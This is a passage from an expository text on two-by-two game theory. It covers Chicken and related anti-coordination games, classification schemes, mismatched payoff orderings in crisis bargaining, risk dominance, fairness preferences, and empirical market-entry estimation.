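The formula gives payoffs of 60, 30, 0 and −20 for these values, whereas the simulated Hawks and Mice averaged 80, 29, 19.5 and −19.5. Most of the discrepancy is in contests between a Hawk and a Mouse, which ended early and so earned both animals a bonus for saving time. The formula does not include time. If two doves displayed at each other for so long that it cost each of them more than V/2, R would fall below S, and the game would be Leader as long as R stayed above P.

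In the Snowdrift game, clearing the drift is worth b to each driver and takes a total effort of c. A driver yields by shovelling and insists by staying in the car. If one driver shovels, that driver gets S = b − c and the other gets T = b. If both shovel, they split the work and each gets R = b − c/2. If neither shovels, they stay stuck and each gets P = 0.

Here T − R = c/2, which is always positive, and S − P = b − c. The game is therefore Chicken only if b exceeds c, that is, if a driver would rather do all the work than stay stuck. If c is between b and 2b, clearing the drift is worthwhile only if the other driver helps, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If c is above 2b, even half the work outweighs the benefit of a clear road, and both drivers do best to stay in their cars.

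In the mixed equilibrium, each driver stays in the car with probability c/(2b − c). With b = 9 and c = 6, the payoffs are 9, 6, 3 and 0, and each driver stays in the car half the time. The running example has the same payoffs except that R is 7 rather than 6, as if two people shovelling together could clear the drift with a total effort of 4 instead of 6. If they got in each other's way and each had to work as hard as one person alone, R would equal S and the game would be a Volunteer's Dilemma.

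Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift are mathematically the same game. Subtracting b − c from every Snowdrift payoff, which doesn't change either player's choices, leaves c, c/2, 0 and c − b. These are the Hawk-Dove payoffs when the prize, which here is avoiding the shoveling, is worth c and the injury cost is 2b − c.

### Comparing 2R with T + S

The payoff ordering does not determine whether two players who both yield get a larger total than a yielder and an insister. They do if 2R > T + S, a condition that many definitions of the Prisoner's Dilemma add, including Marshall's and Fort and Sicardi's. Fort and Sicardi explain in a footnote that two cooperators should each get more than the average payoff of an exploiter and a victim. Otherwise, two people who play repeatedly could do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by always cooperating.

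The psychologists Ells and Sermat argued in 1966 that a proper game of Chicken should also meet the condition that 2R is greater than T + S. The running example meets it, since 2R is 14 and T + S is 12. If T rises from 9 to 12, T + S becomes 15 and the condition fails, but the payoff ordering and the two pure equilibria stay the same. Leader and Hero can never meet the condition, because T and S are both above R.

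One reason to divide Chicken at this point comes from separating the players' shared interests from their conflicting ones. Marris and colleagues mention a classification of symmetric games that does this by writing each payoff table as the sum of two others. In the first, each player gets half of their combined payoff. In the second, which is zero-sum, one player gets half the difference between their payoffs and the other loses the same amount.

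Suppose both drivers are yielding in the running example and one switches to insisting. The combined payoff falls from 14 to 12, so each driver loses 1 in the shared part of the game. The insister gains 3 in the zero-sum part, for a net gain of 2. If T is raised to 12, the same switch increases the combined payoff from 14 to 15, and the insister gains 0.5 from the shared part and 4.5 from the zero-sum part. Insisting against a yielder can therefore lower or raise the combined payoff, depending on the version of Chicken, but the yielder loses 4 in both of these cases.

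Huertas-Rosero, in *A Cartography for 2x2 Symmetric Games*, also divides Chicken in two, and the sample payoffs lie on opposite sides of the condition. The payoffs are 5, 4, 2 and 1 in the first table and 5, 3, 2 and 1 in the second. In both, the yielder and the insister average 3.5, which is less than the 4 for mutual yielding in the first table but more than the 3 in the second.

Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift fall exactly on the dividing line, where T + S equals 2R. In Hawk-Dove both equal V, because a hawk that meets a dove takes the prize without damaging it. In Snowdrift both equal 2b − c, because the same work has to be done whoever does it. Marris and colleagues' example of Chicken, with payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −9, is also on the line. Requiring a strict inequality would exclude the standard biological version of the game, so it is better to treat the condition as a distinction within Chicken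 than as part of its definition. The condition does limit what one can conclude from experiments, because mutual yielding is the best joint result in Duffy and Feltovich's game but not in the simulated contests between Hawks and Mice, where T + S is 99.5 and 2R is 58.

### Counting the games

Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 taxonomy of two-by-two games covers the 78 distinct games without ties, twelve of which are symmetric. In a symmetric game both players have the same payoff ordering. There are 24 possible orderings, but they form twelve pairs that differ only in the names of the strategies. In 2015 Bryan Bruns proposed a name for each of the twelve games, keeping established names where he could.

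| A player's best response | Games and orderings | Pure equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite choice | Chicken (T > R > S > P), Leader (T > S > R > P), Hero (S > T > R > P) | Two |
| The same choice | Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S), Assurance (R > P > T > S), Coordination (R > P > S > T) | Two |
| Always insist | Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S), Deadlock (T > P > R > S), Compromise (T > P > S > R) | One |
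| Always yield | Concord (R > T > S > P), Harmony (R > S > T > P), Peace (R > S > P > T) | One |

Both players have the same favourite outcome in only six of the twelve games, those in which R is the highest payoff. Rapoport gave this as his reason for calling eight of the games trivial, but it does not apply to two of them, Deadlock and Compromise. In those two, each player's favourite outcome is to insist while the other yields, but both have a dominant strategy, and playing it gives each their second-best outcome.

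To find how many of the 78 games have two pure equilibria, we can start with all 576 pairs of rankings. Each player has 24 possible rankings. Under six of them, the player wants to choose a different strategy from the other player, under another six the player wants to match, and under the remaining twelve the player has a dominant strategy. A game has two pure equilibria if both players want to differ or both want to match, which happens in 6 × 6 + 6 × 6 = 72 of the 576 pairs.

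Each game appears four times among the 576, because each player's strategies can be listed in either order. Dividing by four leaves 18 games with two pure equilibria out of 144. Six of these are the symmetric games in the top two rows of the table, which don't change when the players swap roles. The other twelve form six mirror-image pairs. Counting each pair as one game gives 12 games out of 78. The same method gives nine games with no pure equilibrium, and the remaining 57 have one.

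In six of the twelve games with two equilibria, the players prefer the same equilibrium, and in the other six they prefer different ones. Chicken, Leader and Hero are three of the latter six, and in the remaining three the two players have different payoff orderings.

If we draw the four payoffs of a symmetric game independently from the same continuous distribution, all 24 orderings are equally likely, so a quarter of symmetric games are anti-coordination games and a twelfth are Chicken. Huertas-Rosero gets the same fractions geometrically, by representing each symmetric game as a point on a sphere. Real contests need not be spread evenly over the possible payoff tables, so the fractions among them may differ.

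### A map of neighbouring games

David Robinson and David Goforth made a map that shows which games are close to each other, unlike Rapoport and Guyer's list. Two games are neighbours on the map if swapping two adjacent outcomes in one player's ranking turns one game into the other. Each player's ranking allows three such swaps (the lowest two, middle two or highest two outcomes), so every game has six neighbours. The map arranges 144 games in a twelve-by-twelve grid, with the symmetric games along one diagonal. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* (2010) notes that this simple rule arranges the games by several important properties, including their numbers of dominant strategies and equilibria. *TMGBench* (2024), a test of strategic reasoning in language models, takes its games from this grid.

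Moving from one symmetric game to another takes two steps, because both players' rankings have to change. The first step from Chicken to the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, produces a game in which only one player prefers a crash to backing down.

If T stays the highest payoff, alternately exchanging the lowest two payoffs and the middle two produces a loop of six symmetric games. Starting from Chicken, exchanging S and P gives the Prisoner's Dilemma, and then exchanging R and P gives Deadlock. The next exchanges give Compromise, Hero (here in its other ordering, T > S > P > R), Leader and then Chicken again. The three anti-coordination games are adjacent on this loop, with Leader between Chicken and Hero. Chicken is also next to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Hero is next to Compromise. The Prisoner's Dilemma and Compromise both have a dominant strategy, but when both players follow it, they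 get their second-worst payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma and their second-best in Compromise.

Bruns uses the map to name far more than twelve games. A game in which the players have different payoff orderings takes a name from each ordering. Harmony combined with Chicken, for instance, is the game economists call the Samaritan's Dilemma. When two payoffs are tied, the game's name includes a word for the tie's position in the ranking. The game on the border between Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma, where S and P are tied, is called Low Dilemma because those are the two lowest payoffs. The Volunteer's Dilemma is called Middle Battle ("Battle" is Bruns's name for Leader).

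Including ties increases the 78 games to 726. *Visualizing 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (Marris, Gemp and colleagues, 2024) compares this figure with a much coarser sorting into 15 classes, based only on best responses. If we can rename one player's strategies, all twelve strict games with two pure equilibria fall into one class, which puts Chicken with Stag Hunt. This grouping is reasonable for finding equilibria but less useful for predicting behaviour, because players agree on the best outcome in Stag Hunt but not in Chicken.

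### Preemption games and perceived similarity

Rapoport and Guyer sorted their 78 games into ten categories by comparing the equilibria with what they called the natural outcome. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), a reclassification in the journal *Games*, sets out their procedure:

1. If both players have a dominant strategy, they play it.
2. If only one player does, the other chooses the best response to it.
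3. If neither does but the game has a single Pareto-efficient outcome, that is the natural outcome.
4. Otherwise, each player chooses the strategy with the better worst case.

Chicken reaches the last step because neither player has a dominant strategy and three outcomes are efficient. A player who yields gets at least 3, while one who insists may get 0, so the natural outcome is for both to yield. Leader and Hero, with two efficient outcomes each, also reach the last step and have the same natural outcome. The natural outcome is not an equilibrium in any of the three games.

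Rapoport and Guyer put such games in a category called "two equilibria without equilibrium outcome", or preemption games. Each player has a reason to be the first to leave the natural outcome, while the other is still being cautious. Only one other strict game belongs in the category, a mixture of Chicken and Leader. Marshall points out that preempting the other player improves the result for both in Leader and Hero, whereas in Chicken it comes at the other's expense.

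The procedure describes what wary players would do before they start to think about each other, so "natural" does not mean "expected". In all three games, a player who is confident that the other will be cautious should insist.

The 2025 reclassification extends the scheme to all 726 games. It adds a category for games with no natural outcome, bringing the total to eleven, and sorts these categories into five groups. Preemption games belong to the "non-stable" group, which contains 329 games. This group also includes games with no pure equilibrium, such as the strict versions of Matching Pennies, so we learn little about Chicken in particular from its membership in the group.

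The other half of the reclassification distinguishes the three games better. Here, a player assigns a probability p to the other player making the same choice as they do. The expected value of yielding is then pR + (1 − p)S, and that of insisting is pP + (1 − p)T. Yielding is better in the running example if p is above 6/13, or about 46%, and in Leader, with the same numbers rearranged, if p is above 40%. In Hero, yielding is better for every p, because R is above P and S is above T.

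If this is how people reason, a sense of similarity helps players in Chicken and hurts them in Leader. Two drivers who think they are alike both swerve and get 7 each, their best joint result. Two players of Leader who think they are alike both wait and get 3 each, when they could have had 9 and 7. They would do better if just one of them thought they were alike. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* cites experiments in which the rule predicted people's choices in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Battle of the Sexes.

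The rule is more doubtful as advice to a player, because it treats the other driver's choice as though it changed along with the player's own. But when two drivers choose separately, a driver who is sure that a like-minded opponent will swerve gets 9 by going straight and only 7 by swerving.

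## Players who rank the outcomes differently

Two players may rank the outcomes of a game differently. One driver may fear a crash most, which is Chicken's ordering, while the other would rather crash than look like a coward, which puts P above S. To see how this changes the game, we can keep A's payoffs at 9, 7, 3 and 0 and give B the same four numbers in the order of another game.

| B's ordering | B's best response | Pure equilibria, with A's payoff first |
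|---|---|---|
| Leader (T > S > R > P) | The opposite choice | A alone insists (9, 7); B alone insists (3, 9) |
| Hero (S > T > R > P) | The opposite choice | A alone insists (9, 9); B alone insists (3, 7) |
| Prisoner's Dilemma (T > R > P > S) | Insist | B alone insists (3, 9) |
| Deadlock (T > P > R > S) | Insist | B alone insists (3, 9) |
| Stag Hunt (R > T > P > S) | The same choice | None |
| Harmony (R > S > T > P) | Yield | A alone insists (9, 7) |

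If B has Leader preferences, the players still disagree over which equilibrium is better, since each prefers the one in which they insist. But B loses less than A in the equilibrium where they give way, because B gets 7 instead of 9 while A gets 3 instead of 9.

If B has Hero preferences, both players' favourite outcome is for A to insist and B to yield, so they have nothing to dispute. The reverse, where A yields and B insists, is still an equilibrium because B would insist if A were certain to yield, but neither player has a reason to aim for it.

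An opponent with the Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock ordering insists whatever A does, so A does best to yield. The Prisoner's Dilemma player prefers mutual yielding to a crash, while the Deadlock player prefers the crash. This difference does not affect the equilibrium, but it would matter if the two sides could negotiate, because an offer of mutual yielding to avoid a crash would appeal only to the Prisoner's Dilemma player.

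When B is a Stag Hunt player, the best responses form a cycle. If both yield, A gains by insisting. B then does better to insist too, A responds by yielding, and B goes back to yielding. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. With these payoffs, each player insists with probability 2/5 and averages 5.4, as in symmetric Chicken. They crash 16% of the time, even though B prefers to yield when A yields.

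### Called Bluff and Bully

Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing named two of these pairings in *Conflict Among Nations*, their 1977 book on bargaining between states in crises. A Chicken player against a Prisoner's Dilemma player is "Called Bluff", and a Chicken player against a Deadlock player is "Bully". In Called Bluff, the Chicken player may threaten to fight but would rather yield than crash, so the other player gains by standing firm.

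Snyder and Diesing used tables like these to sort real crises by the preferences on each side. O'Neill (1990), in *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War*, calls the work influential and says it covers sixteen historical situations. O'Neill also complains that two-by-two tables are often too simple for such conflicts, and that Snyder and Diesing's own text makes more sense if one side moves after seeing what the other did. The objection about move order has less force against Called Bluff and Bully than against Chicken, because the order doesn't change the result in either game. If A moves first, A yields because B will insist anyway, and if B moves first, B insists and A yields.

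Aggarwal and Dupont, in *Collaboration and coordination in the global political economy*, apply Called Bluff to the sharing of costs between states. Their example is the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates in the 1960s. The United States asked Germany and Japan to revalue their currencies to relieve pressure on the dollar. Both refused any significant revaluation, and the United States carried a growing burden until the system collapsed. Refusing was the dominant strategy for Germany and Japan, and the United States gave way even though it was the strongest of the three.

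Their account of trade policy suggests the reverse. A country with a large domestic market depends less on trade and can push down the price of its imports with a tariff, so it tends to have Prisoner's Dilemma preferences, while smaller countries tend to have Chicken preferences. If a large and a small country have these preferences, their game is again Called Bluff, but now the small country keeps its market open while the large one protects its own. In these cases, power affects who yields only through its effect on how each side ranks the two worst outcomes.

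Aggarwal and Dupont call the game in the Harmony row "Suasion". The Harmony player wants the job done so much that they will do it alone if necessary, and the Chicken player takes advantage by leaving it to them. During the Cold War, for example, the United States was determined to restrict sales of technology to the Soviet bloc whatever its allies did. European states could profit from such sales without upsetting the balance of power, so the United States had to persuade them to take full part in the controls. The player who gives way gets their second-best outcome in Suasion and their second-worst in Called Bluff.

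### When one player has more to lose

Two players can both rank the outcomes as in Chicken and still have very different stakes. For example, if only A's car lacks seat belts, a crash might give A a payoff of −27 while B still gets 0.

| | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| **A yields** | 7, 7 | 3, 9 |
| **A insists** | 9, 3 | −27, 0 |

Both pure equilibria remain. In the mixed equilibrium each player's probability depends only on the other's payoffs, so A still insists with probability 2/5, while B's probability falls to 1/16. A, the driver without seat belts, therefore goes straight more than six times as often as B, who has them. A's average payoff rises from 5.4 to 6.75, and B's stays at 5.4.

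Most people would expect the opposite, which also follows from risk dominance, a way of choosing between equilibria that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed in 1988. For each pure equilibrium, one calculates how much each player would lose by switching alone and multiplies the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product risk-dominates the other.

If A insists and B yields, A would lose 2 by switching and B would lose 3, so the product is 6. If A yields and B insists, A would lose 30 by switching and B would lose 2, so the product is 60. Risk dominance therefore selects the equilibrium in which A yields. With the original crash payoff of 0 for both drivers, both products were 6, so risk dominance selected neither equilibrium.

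The products measure how robust each equilibrium is to uncertainty about what the other player will do. A should insist only if the chance that B insists is below 1/16, whereas B should insist if the chance that A insists is below 2/5. Suppose each driver's estimate of the chance that the other will insist is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. A then insists with probability 1/16 and B with probability 2/5, while in the mixed equilibrium these two probabilities are swapped.

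| Outcome | Mixed equilibrium | Best responses to random guesses |
|---|---|---|
| A alone insists | 37.5% | 3.75% |
| B alone insists | 3.75% | 37.5% |
| Both yield | 56.25% | 56.25% |
| Both insist | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The two calculations give the same probability of a crash but very different probabilities of each driver getting their way. In the right-hand column, B is ten times as likely as A to get their way, the same ratio as 60 to 6.

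Multiplying all of A's payoffs by a hundred would multiply both products by a hundred and leave the selection unchanged. The selection depends on each player's ratio of T − R to S − P, which compares the gain from insisting against a yielder with the loss from insisting against an insister. The player with the higher ratio insists. The ratio is 1/15 for A and 2/3 for B, so B insists. Political scientists mean something similar by a government's "resolve", though O'Neill says they often use the term vaguely. Robert Powell's models of nuclear crises define resolve as a ratio of differences in utility, because that ratio helps determine who prevails.

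Risk dominance also selects an equilibrium when the orderings differ. With the payoffs in the first table, the Leader player insists against the Chicken player (18 against 14), even though the other equilibrium has the higher total payoff. The Hero player yields (18 against 12), which both players prefer.

For unequal stakes, risk dominance seems to me the more believable of the two predictions, though the evidence is indirect.

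In the mixed equilibrium, A's probabilities stay the same when A's own payoffs change, but people in the lopsided Matching Pennies experiments responded to changes in theirs. Unequal stakes also let the drivers tell their roles apart if both know about the seat belts, and separate roles favoured a pure equilibrium in the Hawk-Dove experiment by Oprea, Henwood and Friedman.

In a small test, Nash's unsolvable coordination game, people tended towards the pure equilibrium that risk dominance predicts, for which the product is 30, compared with 6 for the other. However, none of these experiments tested a game of Chicken in which the crash was much worse for one player than for the other. A rule can also override risk dominance. For example, pedestrians have far more to lose in a collision than drivers do, but at a marked crossing the law commonly makes the driver give way.

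### When money is not the payoff

Experimenters control how much money players receive, but not how players value the outcomes. The 9, 7, 3 and 0 in the running example are amounts of money, and a player who cares about fairness may rank the outcomes in a different order.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple formula for this in 1999. A player who receives x while the other receives y has a payoff of

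x − α max(y − x, 0) − β max(x − y, 0).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β measures how much they dislike being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1 and no greater than α.

When both drivers yield or both insist, they receive equal amounts, so R stays at 7 and P at 0. A driver who insists alone is 6 ahead, so T becomes 9 − 6β. A driver who yields alone is 6 behind, so S becomes 3 − 6α. T exceeds R only if β is below 1/3, and S exceeds P only if α is below 1/2. The same money payoffs can therefore give a player any of four orderings, depending on α and β.

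| | β below 1/3 | β above 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| **α below 1/2** | Chicken | Concord (yielding is dominant) |
| **α above 1/2** | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt |

Weaker feelings leave the game as Chicken but change how often the drivers insist in the mixed equilibrium. If both drivers have an α of 1/4 and a β of 0, the probability of insisting rises from 40% to 57%, because yielding alone has become more unpleasant. If β is also 1/4, the probability falls to 25%.

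A symmetric money table can also become one of the mixed pairings if the two players feel differently about unequal payoffs. If one player has an α above 1/2 and a β of 0 and the other is purely selfish, the game is Called Bluff. The player who hates being behind gets the 9, provided that the other player knows about this aversion.

*Fairness and reciprocity in the Hawk–Dove Game* (Neugebauer, Poulsen and Schram, 2008) reports an experiment on how common these types are. Ninety-four students at the University of Bari played in pairs for 20,000 lire, about €10. Two doves split the money equally, a hawk paired with a dove got three-quarters, and two hawks got nothing. With these amounts, the threshold is 1/2 for both α and β, and selfish players in the mixed equilibrium play hawk half the time.

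Each student first chose a probability of insisting, then stated what they would do if the other player yielded and if the other insisted. A computer played the two sets of instructions against each other 200 times, and each student's more frequent action determined the payment. Finally, the students ranked the four outcomes, with no money at stake.

In the first stage, 44% of the students chose to yield for certain, 26% to insist for certain, and 5% even odds. Based on their conditional answers, the students fell into types that match the four possible best-response rules.

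| Type | Rule | Conditional choices | Unpaid rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materialist | Do the opposite | 53% | 87% |
| Dove | Always yield | 30% | 11% |
| Hawk | Always insist | 6% | 2% |
| Reciprocator | Do the same | 5% | 0% |

The remaining students chose even odds, so they could not be classified. Only 11% leaned towards insisting against a hawk, which would have cost them a quarter of the money to deny the hawk three-quarters. People typically reject an offer of a quarter more often than that in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a split and the other can reject it and leave both with nothing.

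Neugebauer and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Mutual yielding in their game does not increase the total payoff, so people who care about the total have no reason to favour it. Kindness is also riskier in their game, because a player who yields invites the other to take three-quarters, whereas someone who proposes an equal split in the Ultimatum Game can count on getting half. The first reason applies less to the running example, where mutual yielding does raise the total, so we might see more mutual yielding there.

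The payment rule makes the types harder to interpret. A selfish student who gave the instruction "always insist" would have forced any Materialist to yield, so some of the Hawks may have wanted money rather than revenge. A later session with 24 students at the University of Hannover avoided this problem because the first player made a single choice and the second player only responded to it. The results were similar, with 83% of second players yielding to a hawk and 58% insisting against a dove. When another eleven second players saw the actual choice before deciding, two of the five who faced a hawk insisted and three of the six who faced a dove yielded. This may mean that players reciprocate more when they have seen the actual choice, but eleven people are too few to tell.

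The Doves are the most puzzling group, because Fehr and Schmidt's formula can produce them in this game only if people mind being ahead more than being behind, which Fehr and Schmidt rule out. When asked to rank the outcomes, most of the students whose choices were not Materialist gave a Materialist ranking, so their choices may not have reflected settled preferences.

A Materialist majority does not guarantee that most pairs play Chicken. If 53% of people are Materialists and they meet at random, both players are Materialists in only 28% of pairs. In another 32%, a Materialist meets a Dove, and their game has only one equilibrium, in which the Materialist insists.

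### Mistaking the other player's ordering

Zagare and Slantchev's *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* defines a game of complete information as one in which every player's payoffs are common knowledge. Without that knowledge, a Chicken player can make several kinds of mistake.

If B is a Prisoner's Dilemma player and A mistakes B for a Chicken player, A may insist in the hope that B will back down. They then crash, and A gets 0 instead of the 3 that yielding would have brought. A can also make the opposite mistake, taking B for a Prisoner's Dilemma player when B is a Chicken player, and yield. If B insists, A gets 3 and may never discover the mistake, because B did what A expected and yielding was the best response.

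Misjudging a Stag Hunt player is dangerous in another way. Such a player insists only as protection against an opponent who insists, so a show of firmness that would make a Chicken player yield causes a crash instead. The economists Acemoglu and Wolitzky study a repeated conflict of this kind, in which each side gradually learns the other's type and mutual suspicion can lead to spirals and traps.

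Suppose A is unsure which ordering B has, and assigns probability r to the Prisoner's Dilemma ordering and 1 − r to Chicken's. If B expects A to insist, B yields with Chicken's ordering and insists with the Prisoner's Dilemma ordering. A then averages 9(1 − r) by insisting and 7(1 − r) + 3r by yielding, so insisting is better only if r is below 2/5. If r is above 2/5, A yields and B insists with either ordering. If B has Chicken's ordering, B therefore benefits from A's suspicion and has a motive to encourage it.

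If A's crash payoff is −27, the limit on r drops to 1/16, so even a slight suspicion that B is the stubborn type removes the equilibrium in which A insists. B would keep insisting unless the chance that A was the stubborn type exceeded 2/5. This is another reason to expect the player with more to lose to yield.

In *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game*, Zwillinger and San Clemente (2023) calculated how much a player loses by misjudging the other's ranking, across all 78 strict games. In their model, one player wrongly swaps two adjacent outcomes in the other's ranking, and the other knows this and exploits it. The mistaken player lost nothing in 44 games and an average of about 1.9 in the rest, on a scale from 1 for the worst outcome to 4 for the best. The average loss fell to about 1 when the player knew that a swap was possible and prepared for the worst case. These averages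 treat ranks as amounts, so they are only a rough guide.

The political scientist Steven Brams gives the example of the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979–1981. Each side's first strategy is to yield and its second is to insist. President Carter believed that Ayatollah Khomeini ranked the outcomes as in Chicken, but Khomeini ranked them as in Deadlock. Carter's own ranking was that of Concord, so yielding was his dominant strategy, and Khomeini's best response was to insist under either ranking. Carter's mistake therefore makes no difference in a single simultaneous choice. It matters if Carter tries pressure, because a Chicken player who believes that obstinacy will lead to a crash prefers to compromise, while a Deadlock player prefers the crash.

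Zwillinger and San Clemente present their problem as new, but O'Neill had already described "hypergames", in which one side misunderstands the other's goals. Researchers had applied them to the fall of France in 1940 and the Suez crisis. O'Neill thought ordinary games of incomplete information could handle the same conflicts.

An opponent's ranking of the outcomes is difficult to find out, even for researchers with time to ask. O'Neill describes a researcher who interviewed Greek students about the Cyprus crisis but could not talk to their Turkish counterparts. Another sent questionnaires about nuclear disarmament to the US Senate and the Soviet Politburo. Thirty-two senators answered, but no one from the Politburo did. Theorists have also disagreed about the ranking in nuclear deterrence. Zagare derived a Prisoner's Dilemma from a set of axioms, while Brams and Marc Kilgour criticised the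 assumptions and arrived at Chicken.

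## When competition produces these games

The payoffs in a game come from things like prices, costs and the risk of an accident. Two rivals who must each act or hold back are in an anti-coordination game if and only if each does better by acting when the other holds back (T > R) and by holding back when the other acts (S > P). Acting is the insisting strategy here.

Competition produces these games only if the rival's action turns the gain from acting into a loss, rather than just reducing it. Contested prizes and shared tasks meet this condition for some payoff values, as in Hawk-Dove and Snowdrift, and so do some decisions that firms and governments make.

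### Entering a market

Suppose two firms are each deciding whether to open a shop in the same small town. Opening costs F. Before that cost, a firm with the town to itself would earn 10, while two firms would earn 3 each because they would share the customers and compete on price. A firm that stays out gets 0. Opening is the insisting strategy, so T = 10 − F, R = S = 0 and P = 3 − F.

If F is under 3, entering is profitable whatever the other firm does, so both enter. If F is over 10, even a monopolist would lose money, so neither enters. If F is between 3 and 10, entering is profitable only if the other firm stays out, so each pure equilibrium has exactly one entrant.

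At F = 5, a lone entrant makes 5 and two entrants lose 2 each. In the mixed equilibrium, each firm therefore enters with probability 5/(5 + 2), or 5/7. Both enter 51% of the time, only one enters 41% of the time, and 8% of the time the town gets no shop. Each firm averages 0, because its losses when both enter cancel, on average, its gains when it enters alone.

R and S are equal because a firm that stays out gets nothing whether or not the other enters. The game therefore lies on the border between Chicken and Leader, like the Volunteer's Dilemma. If the firm that stays out already has a shop in the next town and would lose customers to a new rival, S falls below R and the game becomes Chicken. If it instead supplies other shops and would gain a customer, S rises above R and the game becomes Leader, as long as T is still above S.

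Tougher competition after entry makes anti-coordination before entry more likely, because it widens the range of costs at which exactly one firm can enter profitably. If the firms formed a cartel and split the 10, each would earn 5, and the range would shrink to between 5 and 10. If they undercut each other until they earned nothing, the range would widen to between 0 and 10.

### Predicting how many firms enter but not which

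Economists want to infer firms' profits from which firms operate in each town. The usual method is to find the profit figures that make the observed outcomes most probable, which requires a probability for every outcome. In this game, though, when there is room for only one firm, "only A enters" and "only B enters" are both pure equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine how often each occurs. Both have one entrant, so a researcher can still predict the number of firms without predicting which ones enter.

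In *Entry in Monopoly Market*, Bresnahan and Reiss (1990) based estimates of this kind on games of simultaneous and sequential entry and applied them to new-car dealers in isolated markets. They estimated how large a market must be to support one dealer and how large to support two. From these sizes they concluded that monopoly dealers do not block a second dealer from entering, and that a second dealer does not reduce profit margins by much.

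A year later, *Entry and Competition in Concentrated Markets* (Bresnahan and Reiss, 1991) extended the method to five trades in 202 isolated American towns. A typical town was a county seat in the West, at least 20 miles from the nearest town of 1,000 people. Bresnahan and Reiss counted doctors, dentists, druggists, plumbers and tyre dealers from telephone books and trade lists, and visited some of the towns to check the counts. They found no dentist in 32 towns, one in 67 and two in 39.

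They assumed that profits depend on population, local conditions and an unobserved term that is the same for every firm in a town. If all firms are equally profitable, the estimates don't depend on which ones enter. They then used a statistical model, an ordered probit, to estimate the population at which a town can support one firm, two firms and so on.

A druggist or tyre dealer needed a town of about 500 people to set up alone, and a doctor or dentist needed one of 700 to 900. To see how competition changes with entry, Bresnahan and Reiss compared the population needed per firm as the number of firms grew. If two firms need exactly twice the population that one needs, the ratio of the per-firm figures is 1. A higher ratio suggests that competition has cut profits per customer, so each firm needs more customers to break even.

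| Trade | Second firm compared with first | Third with second | Fourth with third | Fifth with fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.56 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| Dentists | 1.51 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| Druggists | 1.68 | 1.55 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| Plumbers | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.08 |
| Tyre dealers | 1.32 | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.11 |

These ratios assume that all firms in a trade have the same fixed costs. The data reject this assumption for every trade except plumbing, though dropping it changes the ratios little.

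The shop example gives almost the same ratio as druggists. If earnings grow in proportion to population, a town needs 10/3 times as many people to support two shops as to support one, which is 1.67 times as many per shop. The first druggist needs a town of about 500 people, so with the druggists' per-firm ratio of 1.68, the second needs a town of roughly 1,700. In a town between those sizes, two potential druggists face an anti-coordination game.

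Most of the change in competition comes with the second and third firms. In one of the trades, price data also show prices falling with the second and third entrants and then leveling off, though they stay above those in a competitive city market. But the ratios measure only changes in competition. A cartel that kept its prices fixed as it grew would also have a ratio of 1, so the plumbers' figures alone do not show whether plumbers compete hard from the start or hardly at all.

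Firm counts also omit information that can affect the answer. High ratios could arise because people with few other opportunities seek out towns where they can be the only dentist. Bresnahan and Reiss could not rule this out without knowing who entered and when. In a wider set of trades, car dealers were an exception to the usual pattern, with a large jump in the threshold at the fourth dealer. That dealer was typically the second to sell General Motors cars, so it was a closer competitor than the third.

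### Estimating profits without choosing an equilibrium

If firms differ, a researcher may want to know how much each is hurt by the other's presence. Economists used to make simplifying assumptions to avoid multiple equilibria. Tamer (2003), in *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria*, instead distinguished incoherent models, which are inconsistent, from incomplete ones, which are consistent but sometimes allow more than one outcome. The entry game is incomplete, but researchers can still learn from it.

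*Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification* (2019) describes a simple version. Firm 1 earns ε₁ if it enters alone and ε₁ − θ₁ if both firms enter. Firm 2's profits have the same form, with ε₂ and θ₂. The firms know ε₁ and ε₂, but the researcher does not. Suppose ε₁ and ε₂ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A firm that enters alone never makes a loss, but a firm that enters alongside its rival avoids a loss only if its ε is at least its θ.

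If both θs are 0.5, both firms enter in a quarter of the possible markets, only firm 1 enters in another quarter, and only firm 2 enters in another. In the last quarter, either firm could enter alone, and the model does not determine which one does. So firm 1 could be the only entrant in anywhere from 25% to 50% of markets.

Now suppose the researcher doesn't know the θs but sees both firms in 25% of markets, firm 1 alone in 45% and firm 2 alone in 30%. Three conditions limit the possible values:

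1. The share of markets with both firms, (1 − θ₁)(1 − θ₂), must be 0.25.
2. Firm 1 must be alone at least as often as that is the only equilibrium, so (1 − θ₁)θ₂ can be at most 0.45.
3. By the same reasoning for firm 2, θ₁(1 − θ₂) can be at most 0.30.

Together they put θ₁ between 0.30 and 0.55 and θ₂ between 0.45 and 0.64, where higher values of one go with lower values of the other. The data cannot narrow the range without further assumptions.

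A researcher who assumes that a fair coin decides who enters gets a single answer, about 0.42 for θ₁ and 0.57 for θ₂, and concludes that firm 2 suffers more from competition. But the same data could come from firms that suffer equally, with θ₁ and θ₂ both 0.5, if firm 1 enters in 80% of the undecided markets and firm 2 in the rest. The researcher would then have mistaken firm 1's luck, or its habit of arriving early, for a difference in profits.

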